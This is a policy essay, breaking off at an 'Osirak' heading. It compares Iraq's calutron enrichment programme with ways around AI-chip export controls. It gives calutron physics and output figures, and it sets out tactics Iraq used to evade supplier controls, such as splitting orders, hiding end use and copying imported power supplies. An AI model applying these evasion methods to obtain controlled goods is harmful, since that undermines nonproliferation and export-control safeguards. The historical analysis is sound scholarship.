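# Alternative routes around a technology chokepoint: Iraq's calutrons compared with older chips, chiplets, clusters and efficient algorithms

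## Bomb material and AI chips as supply chokepoints

In trade and security policy, a chokepoint is a technology or material that is necessary for a goal and has so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Governments exploit chokepoints through export controls, which forbid a sale abroad or require the seller to ask for a licence first. A government that can keep one kind of machine from a rival has less need to police the thousands of ordinary goods around it. American legislators now use the word in this sense. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, presents a bill to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" chipmaking equipment that they cannot build themselves.

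Controls on a supply chokepoint work only while there is no other way to reach the goal. Iraq, whose secret programme came to light in 1991, tried to enrich uranium for a bomb with calutrons, an old type of machine that was easier to obtain than the equipment that suppliers were restricting. AI developers who cannot buy the best chips have four possible alternatives: making chips with older machines, joining smaller chips together (chiplets), running larger clusters of weaker processors, and finding algorithms that need less computation. Whether Iraq's experience is a useful guide to AI depends on what each route costs and what its users must still import.

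### Why the material is the hard part of a bomb

A study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), divides the making of a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the nuclear material, building a device around it, and fitting the device to an aircraft, missile or other vehicle. The first is the hardest. The material has to be fissile, which means that its atoms split readily when they absorb neutrons and release more neutrons as they do, so that a chain reaction can keep itself going. In practice that means plutonium, or uranium rich in the isotope U-235. (Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in weight.)

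Suppliers have little control over bomb design. The basic principles have been widely known for decades, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could be confident in a fairly simple fission weapon without a nuclear test.

Spending on the first bombs also suggests that producing the material was harder than designing the weapon. Of the $1.89 billion that the United States had spent by the end of 1945, about 80% went to the plants that produced fissile material and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons (Wellerstein, *The price of the Manhattan Project*, 2013). The wartime project developed its methods as it went and ran several at once, so a later state would not spend in exactly the same proportions. But material still seems to be the harder part. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes acquiring enough highly enriched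 uranium as the most difficult step in building even an improvised device.

Once a state has the material, the remaining steps can go quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, estimates how long a state would need to make metal bomb components if all the other parts and plants were ready. It would take about 7 to 10 days from highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months from uranium below 20% U-235, which must first be enriched further.

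### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 2 to 5%, and uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), "weapon-grade" usually means more than 90%.

Ordinary chemistry can hardly separate the two isotopes, because they react almost identically. The established industrial processes use the difference in their weight, which is only about 1%. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. In theory, each pass can multiply the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by at most the square root of the ratio of the two molecules' weights, √(352/349), or about 1.004. Enriching natural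 uranium to 90% U-235 means raising that ratio from about 1:140 to 9:1, more than a thousandfold. A diffusion plant for weapon material therefore needs thousands of stages in a row, each with a compressor.

A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a cylinder so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. One machine achieves a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5 between its enriched and depleted outlets, and 30 to 40 stages are enough for weapon-grade material. A centrifuge plant is also easy to hide. It draws around 160 watts per square metre of floor, compared with some 10,000 for a diffusion plant, and gives off too little heat to stand out from other industrial buildings.

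Centrifuge and diffusion enrichment became the processes to control because industry ran them at scale and because a plant that makes reactor fuel can be adapted to make bomb material. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many commercial enrichment plants could produce enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year if their operators rearranged them. A secret plant can also more than double its output of weapon-grade uranium by starting with low-enriched uranium, the material used in reactor fuel, instead of natural uranium. In the 1970s, the main supplier countries agreed to restrict exports of centrifuge and diffusion systems, along with reactors and equipment for extracting plutonium. Complete plants became very hard to buy, but technology for some older methods, including the calutron, remained easier to get.

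Plutonium is made differently. Neutrons in a reactor turn some of the U-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239, which a reprocessing plant then extracts. Chemical separation works here because plutonium and uranium are different elements. A state can take this route without enriching any uranium.

### How much material is enough

The IAEA measures progress towards a bomb in significant quantities. It defines one significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (HEU). At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of U-235 corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium metal, which would fill roughly a litre and a half. Some 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium contain that much U-235, but an enrichment plant needs a good deal more because some of the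 U-235 always leaves with the waste.

These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. They are neither critical masses (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction) nor the minimum needed for a weapon. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. He explains that the IAEA's figure is hard to change because halving it would require about twice as many inspections from an agency that is chronically short of money. The significant quantity is therefore a planning figure, and a partly political one. Even if it were halved, it would still be a fixed and physically small amount. The IAEA calls any sequence of steps by which a state could obtain that amount an "acquisition path".

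### From lithography to a finished AI processor

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and serving it to the public takes many more. A handful of companies control a few of the steps needed to make each processor.

Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and are called immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives the resolution of the company's standard EUV machines as 13 nm, which DUV machines cannot match, although chipmakers can narrow the gap by multi-patterning, which builds one fine pattern from several coarser steps. Even the most advanced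 factories use EUV only for the most intricate layers and print the others with DUV.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, put ASML's share of immersion DUV shipments at 90% and the price of an EUV machine at $150–400 million. They call lithography the most concentrated point in the chip supply chain. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV, which suggests what a newcomer would face.

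The patterned wafer is then cut into dies, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. The logic die does the arithmetic, and its computing power depends partly on the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Companies name nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm). A smaller number means denser transistors, though it no longer measures any part of the chip. Current AI processors from the leading US designers use nodes of 3 to 5 nm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced nodes.

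A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one processor join several dies made for that purpose, called chiplets. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory.

The memory matters because a logic die sits idle whenever data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed beside the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce nearly all of it. It has become the most expensive part of the product. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of component spending at the four largest US designers of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

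Packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Logic dies leave the factory roughly 16 weeks before the finished processor ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipment.

A component can be a chokepoint without being in short supply, as advanced logic dies were in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory ran short. Advanced logic was easier to get for customers TSMC was free to serve, but any it had to refuse would have found very little elsewhere.

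Processors differ so much that the number produced is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of each type produced by its processing power relative to the Nvidia H100, a processor that began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei, a Chinese company, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. These figures reflect theoretical processing power and leave out memory, software and the connections between chips.

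The Dutch government bars ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips, HBM and equipment for advanced packaging, and extends its rules to foreign factories that use American technology to make chips for Huawei. The controls deliberately leave some sales open. Chinese companies can still buy many DUV machines, and President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

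### Ways around a chokepoint

An alternative route reaches the same goal without the controlled item, as when a farmer barred from the only bridge crosses the river by boat. Replication means building the controlled item oneself, as when the farmer builds a second bridge.

The threat from replication depends on the item. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help. Epoch AI thinks China's own efforts to build EUV machines are unlikely to succeed until after 2030. An alternative route may be open long before then.

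Smuggling fits neither heading, because the smuggler still gets the controlled item. The US House Select Committee on China, in *Moolenaar* (2026), describes a large case in which Huawei used a front company to get millions of logic dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Better enforcement might have prevented that, but it does much less against someone who no longer needs the item.

The penalty is how many times more money, energy, time or material an alternative route needs for the same result. If the bridge takes ten minutes and the boat takes an hour, the time penalty is six. A route can have a different penalty for each resource. The boat may be slow but cost almost nothing, in which case the river isn't much of an obstacle unless the farmer is in a hurry.

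Goals differ too. A state that wants material for one bomb has a threshold goal, meaning that a fixed amount is enough. Companies in a commercial race have a quantity goal for computing power, because more is always better. The type of goal depends on the aim and can change within one industry. A state that wants hundreds of warheads cares about output per year, and a group that wants to train one model of a known size can stop at a fixed amount of computation.

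### Another process or another product

Some alternative routes make the same product by another process. A calutron separates isotopes by bending a beam of ions in a magnetic field, a process called electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). HEU from a calutron works the same way in a bomb as HEU of the same grade from a centrifuge, so the later steps need not change. Printing a dense logic die with DUV machines and multi-patterning is intended as the same sort of substitution.

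Other routes reach the same end with a different product. A weapon can use plutonium instead of HEU, and a large cluster of weaker processors can replace a small cluster of strong ones. Gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, which removes part of the need for processors. Chiplets are harder to classify. A processor made of several small dies may match the specifications of one with a single large die, but more of the difficulty of making it lies in the packaging.

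How to measure the penalty of an alternative route depends on whether the route yields the same product. If it does, the comparison can be made per unit, such as the electricity that two processes use for a kilogram of HEU. Different products need a common measure. For bomb material this is the significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235, and for unlike chips it is the H100-equivalent. An algorithm's saving has to be measured by the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, because counting H100-equivalents doesn't capture it.

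Switching products also changes what the maker has to obtain. A state that moves from HEU to plutonium no longer needs an enrichment plant, but it needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and supplier countries restrict sales of those too.

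## How Iraq enriched uranium with calutrons

In a calutron, an ion source vaporises a uranium compound, usually uranium tetrachloride, and knocks an electron off each uranium atom, leaving a positive ion. A high voltage accelerates the ions into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large electromagnet, whose field bends their paths. Lighter ions turn more tightly, so U-235 and U-238 land in slightly different places, where graphite pockets catch them.

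### How far apart the isotopes land

Suppose an ion of mass M and charge q crosses a voltage V. It gains an energy of qV, so ½Mv² = qV, where v is its speed. A magnetic field of strength B then pushes it sideways with a force of qvB, which holds it on a circle of radius r when qvB = Mv²/r. Eliminating v gives:

r = √(2MV/q) / B

Both isotopes have the same charge and cross the same voltage and field, so the radius depends only on the square root of the mass. Since √(238/235) is about 1.0064, U-238 follows a circle 0.64% wider than U-235. At a radius of 1.2 metres, which Iraq used for its large machines, the two radii differ by about 7.6 mm. In the textbook design the ions travel half a circle and land a full diameter away from the source, which doubles the gap to about 15 mm. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, give the same result as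 a short formula: the gap is the radius times the mass difference divided by the mass, or 1.2 m × 3/238. (Iraq shaped its magnetic field differently, so the gap in its own machines would not have been exactly this.)

With a perfectly narrow beam, one pass would give nearly pure U-235. Real ions leave the source at a range of angles, so each isotope lands over a wider area. If the ions fan out by more than about 6.4° to either side, these areas overlap and the isotopes mix. Strong beams are harder to keep narrow, so the designer has to trade purity against output. Erkman and colleagues put the practical limit for an industrial beam at about 100 milliamps, and at that strength one pass enriches uranium to only 10–20% U-235. A second set of smaller machines has to enrich it further.

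A 100-milliamp beam carries only about 21 grams of uranium a day, of which 0.15 grams is U-235. Running nonstop, one beam would take about 450 years to collect the 25 kg of U-235 in one significant quantity. A plant therefore needs hundreds of beams side by side, and their magnets draw power for as long as they run. The beams also stop often, because calutrons work in batches. After each batch, operators have to open the tank, take out the collectors, and wash the walls to recover the uranium that missed the collectors, which is most of what went in.

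### Oak Ridge builds calutrons and gives them up

The United States built such a plant anyway, because in 1942 nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, engineers installed 864 large calutrons, which raised uranium to about 15% U-235, and 288 smaller ones to enrich it further. In the first half of 1945 the plant produced about 6 kg of weapon-grade uranium a month, with part of its feed coming from a new gaseous diffusion plant. This was the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. By mid-1945 diffusion had proved cheaper, and soon after the war the Americans shut down most of the calutrons. They kept a few dozen to separate isotopes for research, industry and medicine.

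The Soviet Union similarly finished a small electromagnetic plant, then lost interest around 1950, once German scientists had helped it get its diffusion plant working. No country that mastered diffusion went on to use calutrons for large-scale enrichment.

American officials therefore saw little harm in publishing what they knew. They released the basic research between 1949 and 1952 and detailed engineering reports from 1955, and inventors patented the key parts. Secrecy would have been difficult in any case, because physicists use the same kinds of magnet, vacuum pump and ion source in ordinary particle accelerators.

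### Why Iraq chose the process in 1981

Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led Iraq's nuclear weapons programme for most of the 1980s, specialised in particle accelerators. He trained in Britain and worked on experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France, and the Iraqi leadership turned to uranium enrichment. Jafar later told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack.

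The idea was older than that. In spring 1979 an Iraqi engineer whom Jafar had sent to CERN asked for construction details of an unusual large magnet. Andre Gsponer, who worked on the same experiment, concluded that Iraq wanted magnets for calutrons. His own account is the main source for this story, but it fits with Albright (1997), *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, which dates Iraq's first work on the subject to the 1970s, based on Iraqi documents and an interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the programme.

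In the second half of 1981 Iraqi scientists compared the ways of enriching uranium. They ranked electromagnetic separation first and diffusion second, and thought centrifuges too difficult. Most of their reasons concerned what Iraq could obtain or make. The open literature described calutrons in detail. The main equipment and the software were not on the suppliers' control lists, whereas diffusion needed many items that were. Iraqi workshops could build the prototypes, because inexperienced engineers find a large stationary machine easier to make than a rotor that spins at very high speed. Each calutron also works independently, so a breakdown in one does not stop the others. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that calutrons also appealed because Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, including hydroelectric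 capacity that stood idle much of the time.

The scientists also noted that the process would need years of development, a lot of money and labour, and far more uranium than would end up in the product. A commercial supplier of reactor fuel could not have accepted these drawbacks. But Iraq only had to reach a threshold, which its planners set at 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb, and it was willing to pay a lot per kilogram to get there.

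### The plan for Tarmiya

Iraq began with experimental machines at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. It first separated uranium there in January 1986. It chose Tarmiya, a site on the Tigris north of Baghdad, for production, and a Yugoslav state company put up the buildings.

Iraq planned to install 90 separators at Tarmiya. Seventy large ones, with a beam radius of 1.2 metres, would enrich natural uranium to about 18% U-235, and twenty small ones, with half that radius, would enrich it further to 93%. Albright derives the expected output from the design. Each large separator had four 150-milliamp ion sources. If it collected uranium 55% of the time, it would produce about 2 kg a month, containing 14 grams of U-235. Seventy of them would collect almost 12 kg of U-235 a year, enough for about 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium if none were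 lost. Other estimates from the time range from 10 to 15 kg, and a few inspectors thought more than 20 kg was possible.

By the IAEA's measure, then, the plant would have needed about two years to make one significant quantity, even if everything worked. And the plan was ambitious. It assumed about 12 grams of weapon-grade uranium per machine per month, when Oak Ridge had managed about 5. Iraq had some grounds for expecting to do better. Its magnets focused the beam more effectively than the wartime ones, and it meant to run the machines by computer. (The Iraqis called them "Baghdadtrons", and Albright avoids the word calutron for them because of such improvements.)

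Enriched feed would have helped even more. If the uranium going in contains 2.5% U-235 instead of 0.7%, each beam carries three and a half times as much U-235. Iraqi planners expected 40 to 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from such feed, and a 1987 study calculated that a stock of 1.7 tonnes would bring the first 15 kg forward by more than a year. Iraq already had almost exactly that much low-enriched uranium from Italy, but it was under IAEA inspection. Iraq says that it asked Brazil for about five tonnes of uninspected material around the turn of 1990, and that Brazil refused. It also tried to make its own feed, first by diffusion and then by chemical methods, but neither got beyond the laboratory. The calutron route therefore didn't require the controlled enrichment plants, but it would have been much faster with low-enriched uranium from them.

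Iraq also built a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of Baghdad, using the Tarmiya drawings and only Iraqi builders. The second plant could have doubled output or served as a backup if an enemy destroyed Tarmiya. In early 1990 the planners decided to finish Tarmiya before equipping Ash Sharqat because they did not have enough trained people for both. When the bombing began in January 1991, the buildings at Ash Sharqat were 80–90% complete but contained no separators.

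The electrical equipment at Tarmiya shows roughly how much power calutrons need. According to Davis and Kay, the main separator building measured about 80 by 120 metres, and two buildings beside it were designed to power it from rows of 64 one-megawatt transformers. That capacity is about 13,000 watts per square metre of floor, more than a diffusion plant draws and about eighty times as much as a centrifuge plant. The actual draw would have been lower, but still noticeably higher than an ordinary factory's.

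### What the machines produced

Eight of the seventy large separators were running at Tarmiya by the end of 1990. Workers had started but not finished the next seventeen and the first five small separators.

The eight machines did badly. In November 1990, their best month, they produced about 150 grams of uranium with an average of 4% U-235, which is 6 grams of U-235 instead of the 115 the design called for. The ion sources kept failing, the currents stayed well below the intended level, and many of the vacuum parts were poorly made. At that rate per machine, all seventy large machines would have taken about 22 years to collect the U-235 for one Iraqi bomb. These machines were in their first year, and new machines usually improve, but the older ones at Tuwaitha were still doing poorly in their third. Albright calculates that in 1990 they reached the equivalent of full design current only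 about 15% of the time.

In all, Iraq declared 640 grams of product from Tuwaitha, at an average of 7.2% U-235, and 685 grams from Tarmiya. Albright gives the Tarmiya average as 4%, and the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives 3%. With either figure, the total is about 1.3 kg of mostly low-enriched uranium containing some 70 grams of U-235, or 0.3% of a significant quantity. Only 7.3 grams of it counted as HEU. The operators made that in 1989 by setting one machine to produce very pure material with almost no output. Hamza told Albright they did this to quieten critics of Jafar's programme.

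The cost of the calutron effort is uncertain. Albright estimates that Iraq spent more than $1 billion on all types of enrichment. Davis and Kay, writing early on, when inspectors were still finding buildings, estimated $2–3 billion for Tarmiya alone and $5–10 billion for the whole nuclear programme, with 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

### What Iraq had to import

Iraq wanted to make the separators itself, mainly for the sake of secrecy. Iraqi officials told the agency, according to the IAEA's fourth consolidated report on Iraq (1997), that the calutron programme had avoided foreign assistance because the risk of discovery far outweighed the technical benefit. This seems to be roughly true of expertise, but it wasn't true of goods. The most detailed account of the purchases is *EMIS Procurement*, on the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, which the Institute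 for Science and International Security published in 2003. Its figures for three of the main items are these:

| Item | Needed for Tarmiya | Bought abroad | Made in Iraq by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft iron for magnets | About 10,000 tonnes | 3,600 tonnes | About 2,000 tonnes |
| Hollow copper conductor for magnet coils | About 600 tonnes (the amount ordered) | About 540 tonnes | None |
| High-voltage power supplies | Almost 1,500 | About 40 | Copies of imported models, largely from imported parts |

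Six European companies supplied the iron for the magnets. Iraq had its own foundry from 1988, built by a foreign contractor, but could not make iron of the right quality there until June 1990. Until then, it ordered magnet parts in rough form and finished them in Iraq, so that the drawings would not reveal what the parts were for. One European foundry received an order for six large pieces from an Iraqi state company and, at about the same time, an order for 28 from another European firm. Six of the 28 had the same specifications as the pieces the Iraqi company had ordered.

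Power supplies worried the Iraqis more, because few companies made the kind they needed and an order for 1,500 would have attracted attention. They bought small batches from seven firms in Germany, Denmark, Italy and the United States, then took some apart and copied them. An American company, Universal Voltronics, sold them six for about $1 million on the assurance that they were for radio-frequency heating and similar work. Most of the components for the copies still came from abroad, although none was expensive or hard to find.

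Copper was the weakest point, because Iraq could not make the conductor and bought it from one Finnish company, Outokumpu. Iraqi officials were nervous that such specialised orders would attract attention, but as far as they could tell the company never suspected anything. Instead of the controlled grade of graphite, Iraq bought the next best grade, which needed no export permit. The Yugoslav builders believed they were putting up a factory for heavy military equipment, and could not go back into a building once they had handed it over.

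By 1990 Iraqi workshops could make separators at a fair rate. A United Nations inspection report from August 1991 found that their capacity matched the amount of equipment Iraq had declared, and that the uranium feed supply would have been roughly enough to run Tarmiya at full capacity. But the programme could not continue without imports. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a UN embargo cut off trade in ordinary goods as well as controlled ones. Most of the copper for Tarmiya had already arrived, but Ash Sharqat would have needed about the same amount, and Iraq could not make it.

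### How far Iraq was from a bomb's worth

Before the war, American officials thought Iraq was five or ten years from having enough material for a bomb. In August 1991 they told the Associated Press, in a report Lovins quotes in *Lessons from Iraq*, that Iraq had been only a year or two away. A year later, Davis and Kay estimated 18 to 30 months. They said they did not know whether Iraq could have brought all seventy large separators up to design performance.

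Later evidence makes the short end of that range look unlikely. The first inspectors relied on what the Iraqis told them and on the equipment they could see, and they misunderstood Iraq's statement that its machines at Tuwaitha had an "availability" of 35%. They took this to mean that the machines produced at their design rate for 35% of the year. Albright later went through the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized in Baghdad. He found that the figure excluded time between runs and meant the share of a run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected.

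Albright estimates that Iraq could not have had its first 15 kg before 1992 with enriched feed, which it had failed to buy, or before mid-1993 with natural uranium, the feed it had. Both dates assume that every machine worked as designed, and he thinks the real dates would probably have been at least a year or two later. Mid-1993 is 30 months after January 1991, so the long end of Davis and Kay's range is about the earliest date Albright allows for natural uranium.

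The programme's managers had known for years that they were late. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes a meeting in April 1987 at which Jafar told senior colleagues that they could not meet the deadline they had promised Saddam Hussein two years earlier. The pilot machines gave unreliable results, and other methods had made little progress because calutrons had taken most of the resources. The officials argued for hours and agreed not to tell Saddam. In her view this was typical. Saddam had weakened the institutions that might have checked on his scientists, so he heard only what they chose to tell him, and rival teams blamed one another.

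In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, an article for War on the Rocks, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq was not on the threshold of having nuclear weapons in 1990, but would most likely have had them by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Albright calls the technology fairly straightforward and sees no reason why Iraq could not have got both plants working nearly as planned, given enough time and money.

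Other assessments of how close Iraq was to a finished weapon range from months to three or four years, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*. They differ partly because some count only the time needed to produce the enriched uranium. A weapon also needs a working design, and Iraq's was incomplete. For the uranium alone, the evidence seems to best support an estimate of three to five years from January 1991. Iraq could enrich uranium with calutrons, but the process was slow, and poor management delayed it further.

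### Centrifuges: replication with German help

Iraq was also trying to build the controlled item, the gas centrifuge. In August 1987 a group that had failed to make diffusion work split from Jafar's organisation, moved to Rashdiya on the northern edge of Baghdad, and began working on centrifuges. The group soon came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the military industries and had fewer scruples about foreign help.

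The group started with an American design from the 1930s and 1940s that it found in the open literature. This machine vibrated, leaked and used too much power, and it never separated uranium. The group made progress with German help. H+H Metalform, a firm that was already helping Iraq with missiles, introduced the Iraqis to people who had worked on German centrifuges. One of these people, Bruno Stemmler, brought secret assembly drawings to Baghdad in August 1988 and later supplied about 70 classified reports. Another, Karl-Heinz Schaab, supplied about 90 more, along with carbon-fibre rotors.

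The parts came from abroad as well. Davis and Kay found special steel for rotors, machines for shaping it and carbon-fibre rotors. All were controlled items that Iraq had apparently obtained easily from Western suppliers. Iraq also had enough aluminium tube for 2,500 centrifuge housings. Controls still prevented it from getting some of the components for the 50 prototypes it wanted, and a German company cancelled a second round of training courses after its government became suspicious.

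By 1990 one prototype centrifuge had reached an output of 1.9 kg a year of separative work, a standard measure of how much enriching a machine does. Iraq needed about 2 kg a year from each of 1,000 centrifuges to meet its goal of 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. The centrifuges also had to run together, and Iraq had not yet linked any into a cascade. It planned to open the full plant in 1994, although the Wisconsin Project describes a slower schedule, with a 500-machine cascade starting up in early 1996.

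Iraq's calutron programme, the alternative route, progressed more slowly than its centrifuge programme despite receiving most of the money. It began more than five years earlier, but based on Albright's later dates for Tarmiya and Iraq's own hopes for the centrifuges, it would have produced enough enriched uranium for a first bomb around 1994 or 1995, perhaps only a year or two before the centrifuges. Much of the difference in speed came from where each team got help. Jafar's team worked largely from published American reports and bought uncontrolled goods, while the centrifuge team depended on a few men who were willing to sell secrets. If those men had refused, the centrifuge programme would probably have stayed where it was in 1988.

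After the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, the leadership decided not to wait for either and ordered a crash programme that month to make a bomb from the HEU fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for Iraq's research reactors. The fuel contained about 41 kg of U-235 and was under IAEA inspection. By December technicians had installed a chemical plant at Tuwaitha that they hoped would recover 26 kg of HEU within two or three months. Bombing ended the effort in January 1991.

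### Why analysts discounted calutrons

Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was interested in enrichment, and they looked for centrifuges. Davis and Kay call the neglect of calutrons a major error, which the IAEA and independent experts also made. Even after inspectors began to find evidence of calutrons, some specialists could not believe that Iraq had committed so much to a method with such a poor reputation.

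The reputation came from Oak Ridge, where the United States had dropped the process because diffusion was cheaper. Experts went on judging it by its price long after the question had become whether a determined state could make it work. They also thought of it as 1940s technology and underestimated what computer control and better magnets could add. Thorne (1992), who had led one of the inspection teams, cites such advances in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* to argue that the process was not obsolete for a user who cared little about economy. The performance of Iraq's machines suggests that he and other inspectors were too impressed by the new technology, but he was right that experts had been wrong to assume nobody would choose such an expensive route.

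The programme was also hard to notice from outside. It bought iron, copper and pumps, which any research laboratory might buy in smaller amounts. IAEA inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, so at Tuwaitha they visited about a quarter of the site, while Jafar's team ran its separators in other buildings. At Tarmiya the power line ran underground, and the plant needed no fence because a military zone surrounded it. The buildings had filters to catch traces of uranium before they reached the air, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

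Erkman and colleagues argue that Western governments must have known about the calutrons and found it useful to let Iraq carry on, so they reject the idea of an intelligence failure. They have good evidence that someone could have known. In 1980 Gsponer drafted a paper that mentioned Iraq's interest in large magnets and named electromagnetic separation as a proliferation risk. But he removed that chapter before sending the paper to diplomats, partly because he feared what might happen to him and his former colleagues, and he tried for two years to interest journals in his wider work without success. The argument that governments did know rests on inference, and the conduct of the war also counts against it. American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant, and the first aircraft to hit it had come from another mission.

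### How the inspectors found them

The ceasefire terms set by the UN Security Council in April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and open them to the IAEA. Iraq declared only the ones the agency already knew about. When the first inspectors arrived in May, they found Tuwaitha in ruins and stripped of equipment, with signs that someone had wrecked some buildings further after the bombing. At Tarmiya, Iraqi officials said the plant made transformers, but the inspectors noticed an enormous power supply and long rows of identical electrical cabinets, which a transformer factory would not need.

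Three more clues emerged over the next few weeks. An Iraqi who had fled the country said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqi crews digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left. Veterans of the wartime American programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, whose layout suggested a calutron plant.

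The second team set out to find the discs. On 23 June guards kept it out of a military base at Abu Ghraib, where the inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving. When they got in three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another base, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove round the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired shots. Some of the loads were uncovered, and the discs turned out to be magnet poles 4.5 metres across.

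On 7 July, under threat of further Security Council action, Iraq declared its electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment programmes and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported. Much of the calutron equipment was buried in the desert. Iraqi crews had tried to blow some of it up, but the iron was too thick. Over the following years, inspectors found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, FAS's digest of the agency's reports.

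## Plutonium as a second route to a weapon

Before Iraq invested in calutrons, it hoped to get bomb material from a reactor. Most nuclear states started that way. Of the eight countries that have announced a nuclear test, six used plutonium in their first one, and the other two, China and Pakistan, used HEU.

### How a reactor makes plutonium

When an atom of U-238 in a reactor's fuel absorbs a neutron, it becomes U-239, which soon decays into neptunium-239 and then, over several days, into plutonium-239. The neutrons come from U-235 splitting in the same fuel. This also releases heat, so the more plutonium a reactor makes, the more heat it has to get rid of. As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat for one day). Such a reactor running at 40 megawatts two-thirds of the time makes about 9 kg a year,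 slightly more than one significant quantity.

Fuel irradiated for weapons contains only about one part plutonium in a thousand. Workers dissolve the fuel in acid and extract the plutonium with solvents, a chemical step that replaces enrichment. The hard part is the radiation, which can kill anyone who stands close to used fuel, so operators have to work by remote control in heavily shielded rooms called hot cells.

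Whereas a calutron changes only how HEU is made, plutonium is another product with the same use, and the bomb has to be designed for it. Some of the plutonium in a reactor absorbs a further neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons. These rule out the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. A plutonium bomb has to use implosion, in which explosives squeeze the material from all sides. The switch would have cost Iraq less than most states, because it was already working on implosion for its uranium bomb. (Among the AI routes, efficient algorithms may be the nearest counterpart, since they too change what a developer needs to have.)

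### Osirak

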